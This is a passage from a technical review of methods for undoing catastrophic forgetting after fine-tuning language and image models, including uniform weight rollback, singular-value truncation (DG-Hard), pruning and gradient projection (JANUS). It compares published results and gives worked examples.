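Thresholds like these might help explain why Huang and colleagues often found new-task scores close to the final model's at an α of only 0.2 to 0.3, where a parabola would predict 36% to 51% of the gain. They attribute this to fine-tuning overshooting the best point, and both explanations could be true.

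Either way, measurements at one end of the line poorly predict where answers will change. Su and Zhang built a simple linear model of how small changes to the weights affect each fact's margin during LoRA fine-tuning. In language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, its predictions for small changes correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of actual forgetting all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a change about 18 times as large as any used to check the linear model. They studied training runs, not rollbacks, but a developer who picks α from the curvature at the base weights is making a similar extrapolation. Testing several models along the line on both tasks is safer.

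## How much does a uniform rollback recover?

In the best result so far, undoing half of an update restored almost all the performance an image model had lost on an old test, without lowering its score on the new task. That model could already do most of the new task before fine-tuning. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and a rollback can also remove changes the developer wanted.

### The procedure

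A developer saves the base weights and fine-tunes the model as usual, then builds several models θ0 + αΔ with different values of α. The developer tests each on the new task and on old abilities, and keeps the one with the best balance between the two. The chosen model runs as fast as the original.

LoRA makes this easier because it stores the update separately, as a product $sBA$ of two small matrices and a fixed scale, so it is enough to multiply $s$ by α. Huang and colleagues instead multiply both $A$ and $B$ by √α, which gives the same product. Multiplying both by α would scale the update by α², which at α = 0.5 keeps only a quarter of it instead of the intended half.

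Published values of α are not always directly comparable, because some papers report the share of the fine-tuned model and others the share of the base model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses δ for the share of the base model, so δ = 0.3 means a retained share of 0.7.

### From image recognition to the alignment tax

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) applied weight averaging, an old idea in optimisation, to fine-tuned image models and called the method WiSE-FT. Their main model, CLIP, matches images with captions, so it can recognise objects from their names alone. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and also tested it on five datasets that show ImageNet's categories in other forms, such as sketches and sculptures.

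| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five other sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Half of the update kept | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The model in the middle beat both endpoint models on both measures. A simpler baseline would be to store both endpoint models and choose one at random for each image, with weighted odds, which would give an accuracy between theirs. The averaged weights did at least as well as this baseline at every α, on ImageNet and on each of the other sets.

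A version of the experiment that trained only the final layer partly explains this. In that version, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' output scores. The models made different mistakes, and each tended to be more confident on the kind of image it handled better, so the averaged scores usually favored that model's answer. But keeping only half of the final layer's update lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

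These tests are also easier for rollback than most cases of forgetting. The old and new tests share their categories, so learning to recognise lemons in photographs can help with sketches of lemons. The old and new tasks may overlap much less when a model learns medicine and loses some of its maths.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models. The "alignment tax" is the loss of other abilities when developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. Lin and colleagues repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt from a 3-billion-weight model and fine-tuned it on those that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

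They then rolled the model back towards the version from just before this training, which could already follow instructions. This gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties for moving the weights. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when replay used up to four times as much old data as there was preference data. (That was still only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.)

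The rollback reduced the reward, as the other methods did. Lin and colleagues still recommend α = 0.2, which by their formula keeps only a fifth of the update, and report that this value reduces the tax without hurting alignment. The two findings are consistent only if the loss of reward at α = 0.2 is too small to matter.

### What recent sweeps found

In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned a model similar to CLIP on photographs of 200 bird species. Their main score is the percentage of photographs for which the model ranks the right name first among all the names in the test. They measured it on the trained species and on 348 bird categories not covered in training, which came from another collection.

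| Retained share (α) | Trained species (%) | Other bird categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 (no rollback) | 91.1 | 71.6 |

At α = 0.5 the model recovered 10.7 of the 11.4 points it had lost on the other birds, and it did slightly better on the trained species too. But fine-tuning had added only 2.2 points on those species, so this is a weak test of whether a rollback preserves new learning. The result also comes from a single training run of one model.

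A second score from the same run shows that a rollback can help even when fine-tuning seems to have caused almost no forgetting. The task was to match a photograph to a description of the bird's features that left out its name. On the other bird categories, the base model scored 13.9% and the fine-tuned model 13.7%, while the model at α = 0.5 scored 15.1%.

Huang and colleagues provide a harder test with Qwen2.5-7B, because their maths training added much more. The figures below are for *orthogonal fine-tuning*, which rotates each weight matrix instead of adding to it. Rolling it back means rotating the matrices less, so the models lie on a slightly curved path. General ability is the average score on tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning.

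| Retained share (α) | Maths (%) | General ability after maths training (%) | Medicine (%) | General ability after medical training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| 0.4 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 46.9 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| 1 (no rollback) | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

At α = 0.4, the model kept the whole 11.6-point gain in maths, and its general ability was back above the base model's. But there was less damage to repair than usual, because orthogonal fine-tuning on maths had lowered general ability by 2.6 points, compared with 12.7 for full fine-tuning on the same data.

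A rollback can also improve the new skill. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* reports that when fine-tuned models could make several attempts at each competition maths problem, they solved more problems after a rollback. Reinforcement learning also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from a rolled-back model. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning had made the model's attempts too similar to one another.

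### Do the curves match the parabolas?

If the old-task loss were a parabola with its minimum at the weights before the update, and the new-task loss were a parabola with its minimum at the weights after it, keeping a share α of the update would leave α² of the damage and 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain. Results in the sweeps were mostly better than this.

| Experiment | α | Damage left: predicted (%) | Damage left: measured (%) | Gain kept: predicted (%) | Gain kept: measured (%) |
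|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.75 | 56 | 43 | 94 | 115 |
| Birds | 0.5 | 25 | 6 | 75 | 118 |
| Qwen, maths | 0.8 | 64 | 83 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen, maths | 0.4 | 16 | none | 64 | 110 |
| Qwen, medicine | 0.8 | 64 | 26 | 96 | 124 |
| Qwen, medicine | 0.4 | 16 | none | 64 | 109 |

Some of these percentages exaggerate small differences. The 124% for medicine is an extra half point on a gain of 2.3 points. Still, in all three runs, some values of α gave a higher new-task score than the end of training, and some gave a higher old-task score than the base model. That can't happen if each end of the line is the best point on it for its own task. The parabolas also describe losses, while these scores measure correct answers.

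In the maths run, by contrast, undoing a fifth of the update (α = 0.8) removed 17% of the damage, about half of what the parabola predicts. A developer who tried only a small rollback there might have concluded that the method hardly works.

### Putting half of the weights back

In *HFT*, Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a cruder method called Half-Reset on Llama 2-Chat 7B, the conversational version of Llama 2. They returned half of the weights in its transformer layers to their pre-trained values. In each layer they picked two of the four attention matrices at random, and one or two of the three feed-forward matrices. Strictly speaking, this is a selective rollback, but it uses no information about which weights matter.

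| Average score | Base model (%) | Chat model (%) | After Half-Reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests of factual knowledge | 22.9 | 5.7 | 13.7 |
| Six tests of general ability | 34.4 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Half-Reset did only about as well as choosing at random between the base and chat models for each question, which would score 14.3% on knowledge and 36.0% on general ability.

Results varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. The model kept 12 of the 14 points that chat training had added on grade-school maths, and nearly all of the gain on a broad exam of school and professional subjects. But it did worse than both of the original models on programming and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. When Hui and colleagues picked the matrices at random from the whole model, instead of balancing the choice within each layer, the grade-school maths score was only 8%, compared with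 12% for the base model and 26% for the chat model.

Half-Reset and α = 0.5 undo the same share of the update on average, but they produce quite different models because Half-Reset keeps all or none of each weight's change, while α = 0.5 keeps half of it. Suppose an update changes two matrices, and each change raises the old loss by 0.20 and lowers the new loss by 0.40, independently of the other change. Both losses are parabolas, as before.

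| Rollback | Rise in old loss | Shortfall on new task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reset one matrix | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Keep half of both changes (α = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Resetting one matrix trades off performance on the old and new tasks at a constant rate, and in this example it is worse than doing nothing. The uniform rollback, however, benefits from the curve in both matrices. This could be why Half-Reset did no better than the coin toss on average, but Hui and colleagues didn't test α = 0.5 on the same chat model, so this explanation is a guess.

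Half-Reset recovered less in models that Hui and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves. After supervised fine-tuning, it restored about 16% of the lost knowledge in a 7-billion-weight model and 19% in a 13-billion-weight one. Average general ability fell by 0.6 points in the smaller model and rose by 2 points in the larger one. Hui and colleagues call this benefit "not robust".

### Choosing the retained share

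No single value of α works everywhere. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing else is known, but they report results at 0.8 for another image model. Lin and colleagues prefer 0.2. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that a middle value was not close to the best for its own training method, possibly because the weights had left the region where linear interpolation works well. Huang and colleagues found that the best value depended on the training setup and the size of the update. Finding it usually requires testing many values, which they consider a drawback of using one α for the whole update.

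Those tests have to include old abilities, because the new-task score is a poor guide to them. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates and got ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the other image sets differed by as much as 8 points. Damage to any old ability that the developer doesn't test could also go unnoticed. For example, α = 0.5 might restore maths and coding but leave a third ability damaged because it needs α = 0.2.

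The measured recovery also depends on how the results are combined. *Spectral Unforgetting* points out that an average can hide a failure on one benchmark, and that a simple recovery score favours models that just return to the base. A good repair should also keep any improvements on tasks outside the training data. Such improvements were common in that paper's fine-tuned models, and a uniform rollback would shrink the weight changes that produced them along with the rest.

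Trying many values and reporting the best score makes a rollback look better than it is. If five models are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. (The inflation is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, since they share some of the luck.)

*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) uses α = 0.875 for a small language model because that value had the highest average on six tasks, 41.50%, compared with 41.37% for the fine-tuned model. But the neighbouring value of 0.75 had the lowest average in the sweep, 41.33%, so the result at 0.875 looks much more like noise than a real peak. The paper describes the difference as too small to establish a general benefit. Chat quality played no part in the choice, so the sweep can't show how the rollback affected the model as an assistant.

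Wortsman and colleagues also list scores of 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% on the other sets for the best α, but they chose α separately for each score, and no single model reached both. A model that did would have averaged 82.25%, while the best actual average was 81.9%. Setting α = 0.5 already gave an average of 81.8%, so searching for a better α raised it very little. A developer can avoid overstating the results by choosing α on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

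### Losing changes that were wanted

A uniform rollback shrinks useful and harmful changes alike. It might damage new facts more than a new style, since a model's style can be roughly right after a partial update, but the city it names is either right or wrong. None of the experiments above tested this by teaching a model new facts and a new style together and then rolling both back. The closest evidence is the edit by Palit and colleagues, which restored old facts but removed some of the new ones. That edit wasn't a uniform rollback, and they didn't measure style for comparison.

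There is better evidence that unwanted behaviour returns. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. Chat training had raised Llama 2's score from 38.5% to 46.0%, and Half-Reset lowered it to 41.7%, erasing more than half of the gain. The lower rewards that Lin and colleagues measured are further evidence, because the reward represented the helpful and harmless behaviour their training was meant to produce. Rolling back a model that had been fine-tuned to remove dangerous knowledge would carry a similar risk, because the base weights still contain that knowledge.

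A rollback can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on the checkpoint it moves towards. If the base model is an assistant that refuses harmful requests, and fine-tuning on a harmless task has weakened those refusals, a rollback should help to restore them. *Spectral Unforgetting* reports such a recovery with a selective method that used no safety data. If the base model is a raw pre-trained model and the update is the safety training, a rollback removes part of that training.

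## Does undoing only selected parts of the update work better?

In the most direct comparison so far, a selective rollback restored about as much lost ability as a uniform one and kept more of what fine-tuning had improved. But the comparison covered only two small models and used a single fixed setting for the uniform rollback. A selective rollback can in principle restore the old task without hurting the new one if the two depend on different weights, as in the example with two weights. However, a developer with only the base and fine-tuned checkpoints has to guess from the weight values which changes did the harm, and different methods for guessing give different answers.

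### Keeping only the strongest components

Abro and Tahir propose DG-Hard, a method based on *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component maps one mix of incoming features to one mix of outgoing features, and its *singular value* measures how strong the component is.

Abro and Tahir assume that fine-tuning leaves two things in each matrix. A few strong components carry the new task, and a large number of weak ones are noise, which builds up because each training step uses only a small random batch of examples. Training for the new task gives the model no reason to remove this noise, even if it disturbs old abilities. DG-Hard tries to remove it from one matrix at a time:

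1. Decompose the update.
2. Find the median singular value. If only a few components carry the new task, the median one must be noise, so it shows how strong the noise is.
3. Multiply the median by a fixed number to get a threshold. For a square matrix the number is about 2.86, and it is smaller for oblong ones.
4. Drop every component that is not above the threshold, and add the others to the base weights at full strength.

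The multiplier comes from the mathematics of random matrices. If an $n$ by $n$ matrix contains only independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, its largest singular value is close to $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$ and its median is about $0.81\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The best cut-off for recovering a strong pattern hidden in such noise is slightly above that maximum:

$$\tau = \frac{4}{\sqrt 3}\,\sigma\sqrt{n} \approx 2.31\,\sigma\sqrt{n} \approx 2.86 \times \text{median}.$$

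Here is a made-up update to a 3 by 3 matrix, split into its components.

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.6&1.6&1.8\\1.6&2.6&1.8\\1.8&1.8&2.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&0\\-0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&-0.2\\0.1&0.1&-0.2\\-0.2&-0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 6, 1 and 0.6. The median is 1, so the threshold is 2.86 and only the first component survives. The repaired update is 2 everywhere. Some weights have moved back towards the base model, but the ones that had changed by 1.6 are now further from it. DG-Hard rolls back patterns, and individual weights can go either way. (The theory behind the threshold needs matrices far larger than this one.)

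In one feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, DG-Hard kept 30 of 3,072 components. Repairing a whole model took at most three minutes on one GPU, with no data and no settings to choose.

Abro and Tahir tested DG-Hard on full fine-tuning. It isn't much use for a merged LoRA update. A rank-8 update has at most eight nonzero singular values, so the median is zero, which makes the threshold zero, and DG-Hard removes nothing except perhaps rounding errors.

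### Scoring the damage and the improvements separately

Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's maths score from 80 to 40 and raises its reading score from 50 to 60. Restoring the base model discards all the fine-tuning and gives scores of 80 and 50, an average of 65. A repair that raises maths to 70 and keeps reading at 60 also averages 65, so the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

Abro and Tahir therefore sort the benchmark scores into damaged, improved and unchanged before judging any repair, with a cut-off of 3 points. If $s_B$, $s_F$ and $s_R$ are the scores of the base, fine-tuned and repaired models, then

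$$\text{healed} = \frac{s_R - s_F}{s_B - s_F}, \qquad \text{preserved} = \frac{s_R - s_B}{s_F - s_B}.$$

Healing is averaged over the damaged scores and preservation over the improved ones. In the example, full reversion heals 100% and preserves nothing, while the other repair heals 75% and preserves 100%.

These ratios are unstable when fine-tuning changes a score only slightly. Abro and Tahir found that scores drifted by about 1 point between repeated measurements, which is a third of a 3-point drop.

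### DG-Hard against a uniform rollback

Abro and Tahir compared DG-Hard with a uniform rollback at α = 0.5 on their 14 fine-tuned models. The results below combine some of their size groups.

| Measure | DG-Hard (%) | Uniform, α = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Healed, all 30 damaged scores | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Healed, 19 drops of 3 to 10 points | 74.6 | 65.1 |
| Healed, 11 larger drops | 91.7 | 95.7 |
| Preserved, 55 improved scores | 73.1 | 55.8 |
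| Target-task score kept | 97.3 | 97.5 |

DG-Hard's lead in recovering lost performance comes entirely from the mild drops, where the measurement is least reliable. The uniform rollback did slightly better on the larger drops. For example, after medical training had nearly wiped out Qwen's grade-school maths ability, the uniform rollback brought the score back to 85.9% and DG-Hard to 81.6%. DG-Hard's main advantage is that it preserved more of the improvements.

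Both methods also harmed some abilities that fine-tuning had left largely unchanged. Of the 41 unchanged scores, six ended at least 3 points below the base model after DG-Hard, and four did after the uniform rollback. The worst case for DG-Hard was a Qwen model trained on logical reading questions. After fine-tuning, its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was within 3 points of the base model's 47.7%, but DG-Hard lowered it to 28.9%.

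The results also differed between the two models. Abro and Tahir scored each case by combining average performance on other benchmarks with performance on the target task. DG-Hard won six of the seven Qwen cases and tied the other. Of the seven Llama cases, the uniform rollback won four, DG-Hard won one, and two were ties. Abro and Tahir suggest that Qwen's training in long reasoning may explain the difference, but they have not tested this.

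They trained each model only once and tried only one α. Since the best α varies so much between models, some of DG-Hard's advantage might disappear against a tuned uniform rollback. Another comparison partly addresses this by adjusting the methods to keep about the same amount of the update, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. These are the results for Qwen after training on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, when the methods keep about half of the update's size.

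| Model | Grade-school maths (%) | Science questions (%) | HellaSwag, common sense (%) | Pronoun puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| DG-Hard | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Uniform rollback | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 85.7 |

The uniform rollback again repaired more of the damage, but it lost most of the improvement on HellaSwag and some of the new skill. The results here depend on which parts of the update a method removes, as well as how much it removes.

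It is less clear what kind of improvement DG-Hard preserves. Qwen's HellaSwag score rose from 50.6% to between 85% and 89% after each of the seven fine-tuning runs, whether the training data covered medicine, logic or pronouns. The runs probably all taught Qwen to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected way, since such different datasets are unlikely to have taught it the same amount of common sense. These gains account for seven of the 12 largest improvements in the study. DG-Hard may therefore be especially good at preserving a simple answering habit, which a few strong components could plausibly produce.

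### Refusals after the repair

Abro and Tahir also tested the repaired models in the six runs where they measured refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each version refused.

| Model and fine-tuning task | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | After DG-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0 | 81.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, matching answers to questions | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
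| Qwen, medicine | 95.0 | 99.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama, matching answers to questions | 87.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama, medicine | 87.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 |

Wherever fine-tuning had weakened refusals, DG-Hard recovered more than half of the loss. The one poor result was for Qwen after medical training, where the repaired model refused fewer harmful prompts than either of the other versions. Abro and Tahir report no large degradation in any case, but this repaired model scored 8 points below the fine-tuned model.

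A model can also refuse too many safe prompts. After Qwen was trained to match answers to questions, the share of safe prompts it refused rose from 2.8% to 15.6%, and DG-Hard brought it down to 4.0%. Llama's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.14 after the pronoun training, and DG-Hard brought it down to 0.09.

A uniform rollback might also have restored refusals, since both base models already refused most harmful requests, but Abro and Tahir did not run the safety tests on it. Their results show that DG-Hard usually restores refusals, but not that a selective method does this better than a uniform one.

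### Is the removed part really noise?

Some evidence supports the noise account. In the Llama matrix where DG-Hard kept 30 components, the strengths of the other 3,042 closely matched what random-matrix theory predicts for pure noise. DG-Hard also removed most of each update with little harm to the new skill, keeping 31% of the update's size for Qwen's pronoun training and 19% for Llama's medical training.

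But a component can look random and still be useful. If fine-tuning teaches a model thousands of unrelated facts, and each one changes the weights a little in its own direction, the sum could look a lot like noise, with no component strong enough to stand out as learned. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that DG-Hard can fail when the useful part of an update is spread out like this, though they expect such cases to be a minority.

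Their own results for Llama suggest that this is a real problem. Training on medical questions raised its score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, from 34.7% to 56.6%. DG-Hard then lowered the score to 38.5%, keeping only 17% of the gain. It also kept 17% of a similar gain after training on yes-or-no strategy questions, and 11% after training on whether one sentence follows from another. If the weak components were only noise, removing them would be very unlikely to erase most of these gains.

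The threshold may have been too strict. When Abro and Tahir kept 43% of the medical update's size instead of 19%, the MMLU score rose to 44.7%, and the grade-school maths score was still slightly above its original level.

The claim that weak components cause the damage also needs better evidence. Removing most of an update should restore some old abilities whatever the removed part contained. And at equal size, the uniform rollback recovered the larger losses at least as well, although it kept half of every weak component. The experiments show fairly convincingly that Qwen's new skills didn't need most of the weak components, but they provide much less evidence about whether those components caused the damage.

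Repairing different parts of the network separately gives a better clue to where the damage was. In the Qwen model trained on pronouns, repairing only the feed-forward blocks and token embeddings raised the grade-school maths score from 57% to 89%, while repairing only the attention blocks and embeddings raised it only to 58.5%. In the Llama model trained on medicine, the choice of blocks made little difference, perhaps because there was little damage to repair.

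These results all come from models with 3 and 4 billion weights, and mostly from training on short-answer questions. Training on a large body of new facts would be a harder test, because more of the useful change might lie below the threshold.

### Choosing weights by how much they changed

One alternative is to pick individual weights instead of components. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, suggest that forgetting depends on how large a change is *relative to the original weight*. Changing a weight from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles it, while changing another from 0.50 to 0.51 barely alters it. Their method gives each change the score

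$$S = |\Delta| - \overline{|W_0|}\,\frac{|\Delta|}{|W_0|} = |\Delta|\left(1 - \frac{\overline{|W_0|}}{|W_0|}\right),$$

where $W_0$ is the original weight and $\overline{|W_0|}$ is the average absolute weight in its matrix. It typically keeps the 10% of changes with the highest scores and resets the rest.

Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.02, and two weights, originally 0.05 and 0.01, each change by 0.004. Their scores are 0.0024 and −0.004. The second form of the equation shows that any weight smaller than average gets a negative score, and that a larger change to such a weight lowers its score further. The rule therefore favours large changes to weights that were already large.

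Pruning worked very well on Llama3-8B. Averaged over eight fine-tuning tasks, the pruned models scored 81.4% on their target tasks, compared with 81.6% before pruning, and their general ability was within 0.2 points of the base model's 61.3%. For the model trained on one question-answering dataset, a uniform rollback raised general ability from 12.4% to only 12.6%, while pruning raised it to 62.9%.

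Abro and Tahir found almost the opposite with the same pruning rate. Pruning repaired 86.9% of the damage, but it kept only 77.8% of the target score and none of the incidental improvements. In the medical run, the pruned Qwen model scored 60.9% on its target task, below the base model's 63.1%, so pruning had done little more than restore the base model.

The size of the updates may explain the disagreement. In several of the pruning paper's runs, fine-tuning destroyed most of Llama's general ability, which suggests very large changes to the weights. A tenth of such an update might be enough to keep the new skill. Abro and Tahir's models mostly lost much less general ability, so a tenth of their updates may have been too little.

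Huang, Cheng and Wang also found that the right pruning rate depends on how the model was trained. For a Llama model fine-tuned on medicine with LoRA, resetting 3% of the changes raised the general ability score from 56.5% to 61.5% and lowered the target score from 64.0% to 63.2%. Resetting 90% lowered the target score to 58.8%. They suspect that LoRA updates contain fewer redundant changes. Like α, the pruning rate has to be tuned.

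### Undoing more in the early layers

Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, choose what to undo by depth. The early layers of an image network tend to detect general features such as edges and textures, while later layers specialise in the task. Their method therefore keeps less of the update in the early layers. In a network with $L$ layers, the retained share in layer ℓ is

$$\alpha_\ell = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\ell-1}{L-1}.$$

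With 12 layers and γ = 0.2, the first layer keeps 20% of its update, the seventh about 64%, and the last all of it.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP separately on eight classification tasks and tested each version on the other seven. Average accuracy rose from 48.3% to 90.5% on the target task and fell from 48.3% to 38.0% on the others. They then undid part of the update, more of it in the earlier layers, which brought accuracy on the other tasks back to 48.0% and left target accuracy at 90.3%. The choice of layers mattered, because target accuracy fell sharply when they undid more in the later layers instead.

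Besides the two checkpoints, this result required validation data from both the target and the other tasks, which they used to choose γ for each model. A fixed rule that kept 50% of the first layer's update and all of the last layer's also improved a set of 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Combining that rule with a uniform rollback gave a better average trade-off than the uniform rollback alone.

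The evidence for language models is much weaker. In T5, which has one stack of layers for reading text and another for writing it, scaling the writing layers preserved the target score but only slightly improved scores on the other tasks. Scaling the reading layers lowered the target score. Fine-tuning had also raised T5's scores on the other tasks in this experiment, so on average there was no forgetting to repair.

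### When a strong component does the harm

DG-Hard keeps the strongest parts of an update and removes the weakest. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that some of the strongest components cause the damage in models trained with LoRA.

They decomposed the complete fine-tuned matrix, rather than the update alone, and compared its components with those of the base matrix. In fully fine-tuned models, nearly every strong component closely matched an original one. LoRA models had strong components that resembled nothing in the base model, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*. Formally, a direction $y$ in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

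$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the corresponding directions in the base matrix and ε is a chosen threshold.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they shrank the strongest one in each matrix to a fraction λ of its strength and left everything else as it was:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\,u v^\top.$$

Here σ is the intruder's strength, and $u$ and $v$ are its output and input directions. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 the intruder is gone. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, λ = 0.3 removed 33.3% of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pre-training text, and reduced maths accuracy by only 0.1%. In a smaller model trained to spot duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 removed 33.2% with no loss of accuracy. (Shuttleworth and colleagues picked these examples from a range of settings, so they aren't typical results.)

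The improvement didn't come simply from making the weights smaller, because shrinking an original component of similar strength instead of an intruder made forgetting worse. Making the intruders stronger also increased forgetting. Together, these results are convincing evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting.

This doesn't directly contradict DG-Hard's results, because those came from full fine-tuning, which produced almost no intruders among its strongest components. But it shows that strength alone is a poor sign of whether a change is useful. Palit and colleagues' edit supports the same conclusion, since it restored old facts by removing the strongest direction of each update, which DG-Hard would be most likely to keep.

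### When a partial repair breaks the model

Even a developer who correctly identifies the harmful change may be unable to undo it without undoing others. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in its models to the output embeddings, the weights that turn the network's final features into a score for each token. These weights drifted for tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Controlling the drift during training prevented 72.1% of the forgetting with no downside.

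Moving the affected embeddings back towards their base values afterwards recovered at most 3.5% of the loss, and resetting them completely made the model worse. The paper attributes this to the rest of the network having adapted to the drift while it happened. Resetting only the embeddings leaves them mismatched with the other weights. A similar mismatch arises when only one of two weights that the network multiplies together is restored.

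Uniform rollback, which moves both halves at once, did far better. For a Qwen model trained on Korean, it recovered 22.1% of the forgetting at α = 0.9. At α = 0.5, it recovered 81.0% and lost 29.9% of what the model had learned, close to the 75% and 25% that the simple parabolas predict.

A single set of repaired weights also has to work for every prompt. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the fine-tuned weights alone and adding a small side network. A gate applies the network's correction to prompts that look general, but not to those from the new domain. In tests on three domains that the repair system had not trained on, the repaired models averaged 93.4% of the base models' general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' domain score. However, the system needs much more than two checkpoints. It learned from labelled examples of general tasks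 and from nine other fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

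## What does a small sample of old data add to a rollback?

A few hundred old examples let a developer measure which parts of an update caused the harm, rather than guess from the two checkpoints. In the main test so far, a method called JANUS used 256 factual questions to repair a language model fine-tuned on maths. It recovered about half of the lost accuracy on one knowledge test and four fifths on another, and the maths scores barely fell. But the questions came from the same source as the test that recovered more, and the experiments did not include uniform rollback or replay for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the old data.

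### Removing the part that changes the old loss

Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Past, Future, All at Once*, build JANUS on the *gradient* of the old loss, a list with one number per weight that measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If an old example has gradient $g$, a small update Δ changes its loss by about

$$g \cdot \Delta = \sum_k g_k\,\Delta_k.$$

When this sum is zero, the update is *orthogonal* to the gradient, and the old loss stays the same to first order, that is, if we ignore curvature.

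Suppose fine-tuning changes three weights by (0.03, 0.01, 0.02), and an old example has the gradient (1, 2, 0). The predicted rise in its loss is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.05. JANUS subtracts just enough of the gradient to bring this to zero:

$$\Delta_{\text{proj}} = \Delta - \frac{g\cdot\Delta}{g\cdot g}\,g = (0.03,\,0.01,\,0.02) - 0.01\,(1,\,2,\,0) = (0.02,\,-0.01,\,0.02).$$

The third weight keeps its whole change because it doesn't affect the old example. The second moves back past its base value, which offsets what remains of the change to the first. A uniform rollback would have to undo the entire update to bring the predicted rise to zero.

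With several old examples, JANUS stacks their gradients as the rows of a matrix $J$ and makes the update orthogonal to all of them:

$$\Delta_{\text{proj}} = \Delta - J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} J\,\Delta.$$

It does this separately for each layer. If the predicted change is zero in every layer, it is also zero for the whole network.

This projection removes changes that would have lowered the old loss as well as those that would have raised it. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) instead proposes projecting only when the new task's gradient conflicts with the old one. That method works during training and estimates the pre-training gradients, for developers who don't have the pre-training data.

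### A much looser condition than earlier methods use

Many earlier methods constrain each row of a layer's update separately. Some require every row to be orthogonal to every input the layer receives on old examples, and others require every row to be orthogonal to every row of the old gradient. JANUS treats all the weights in the layer as a single vector, so each old example adds only one equation.

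Take a layer with four weights, and an old example with this gradient:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.02&0.05\\0.03&-0.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, so JANUS does not change this update. The row-by-row condition on the gradient requires each row of the update to be orthogonal to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only a row of zeros satisfies that, so this condition would rule out any change.

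The difference is huge in a large model. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, 256 old examples impose at most 256 equations on millions of weights. If the row-by-row condition uses the layer's inputs, every token counts separately, so 256 examples of only 16 tokens each would supply 4,096 input vectors. That could be enough to rule out every update.

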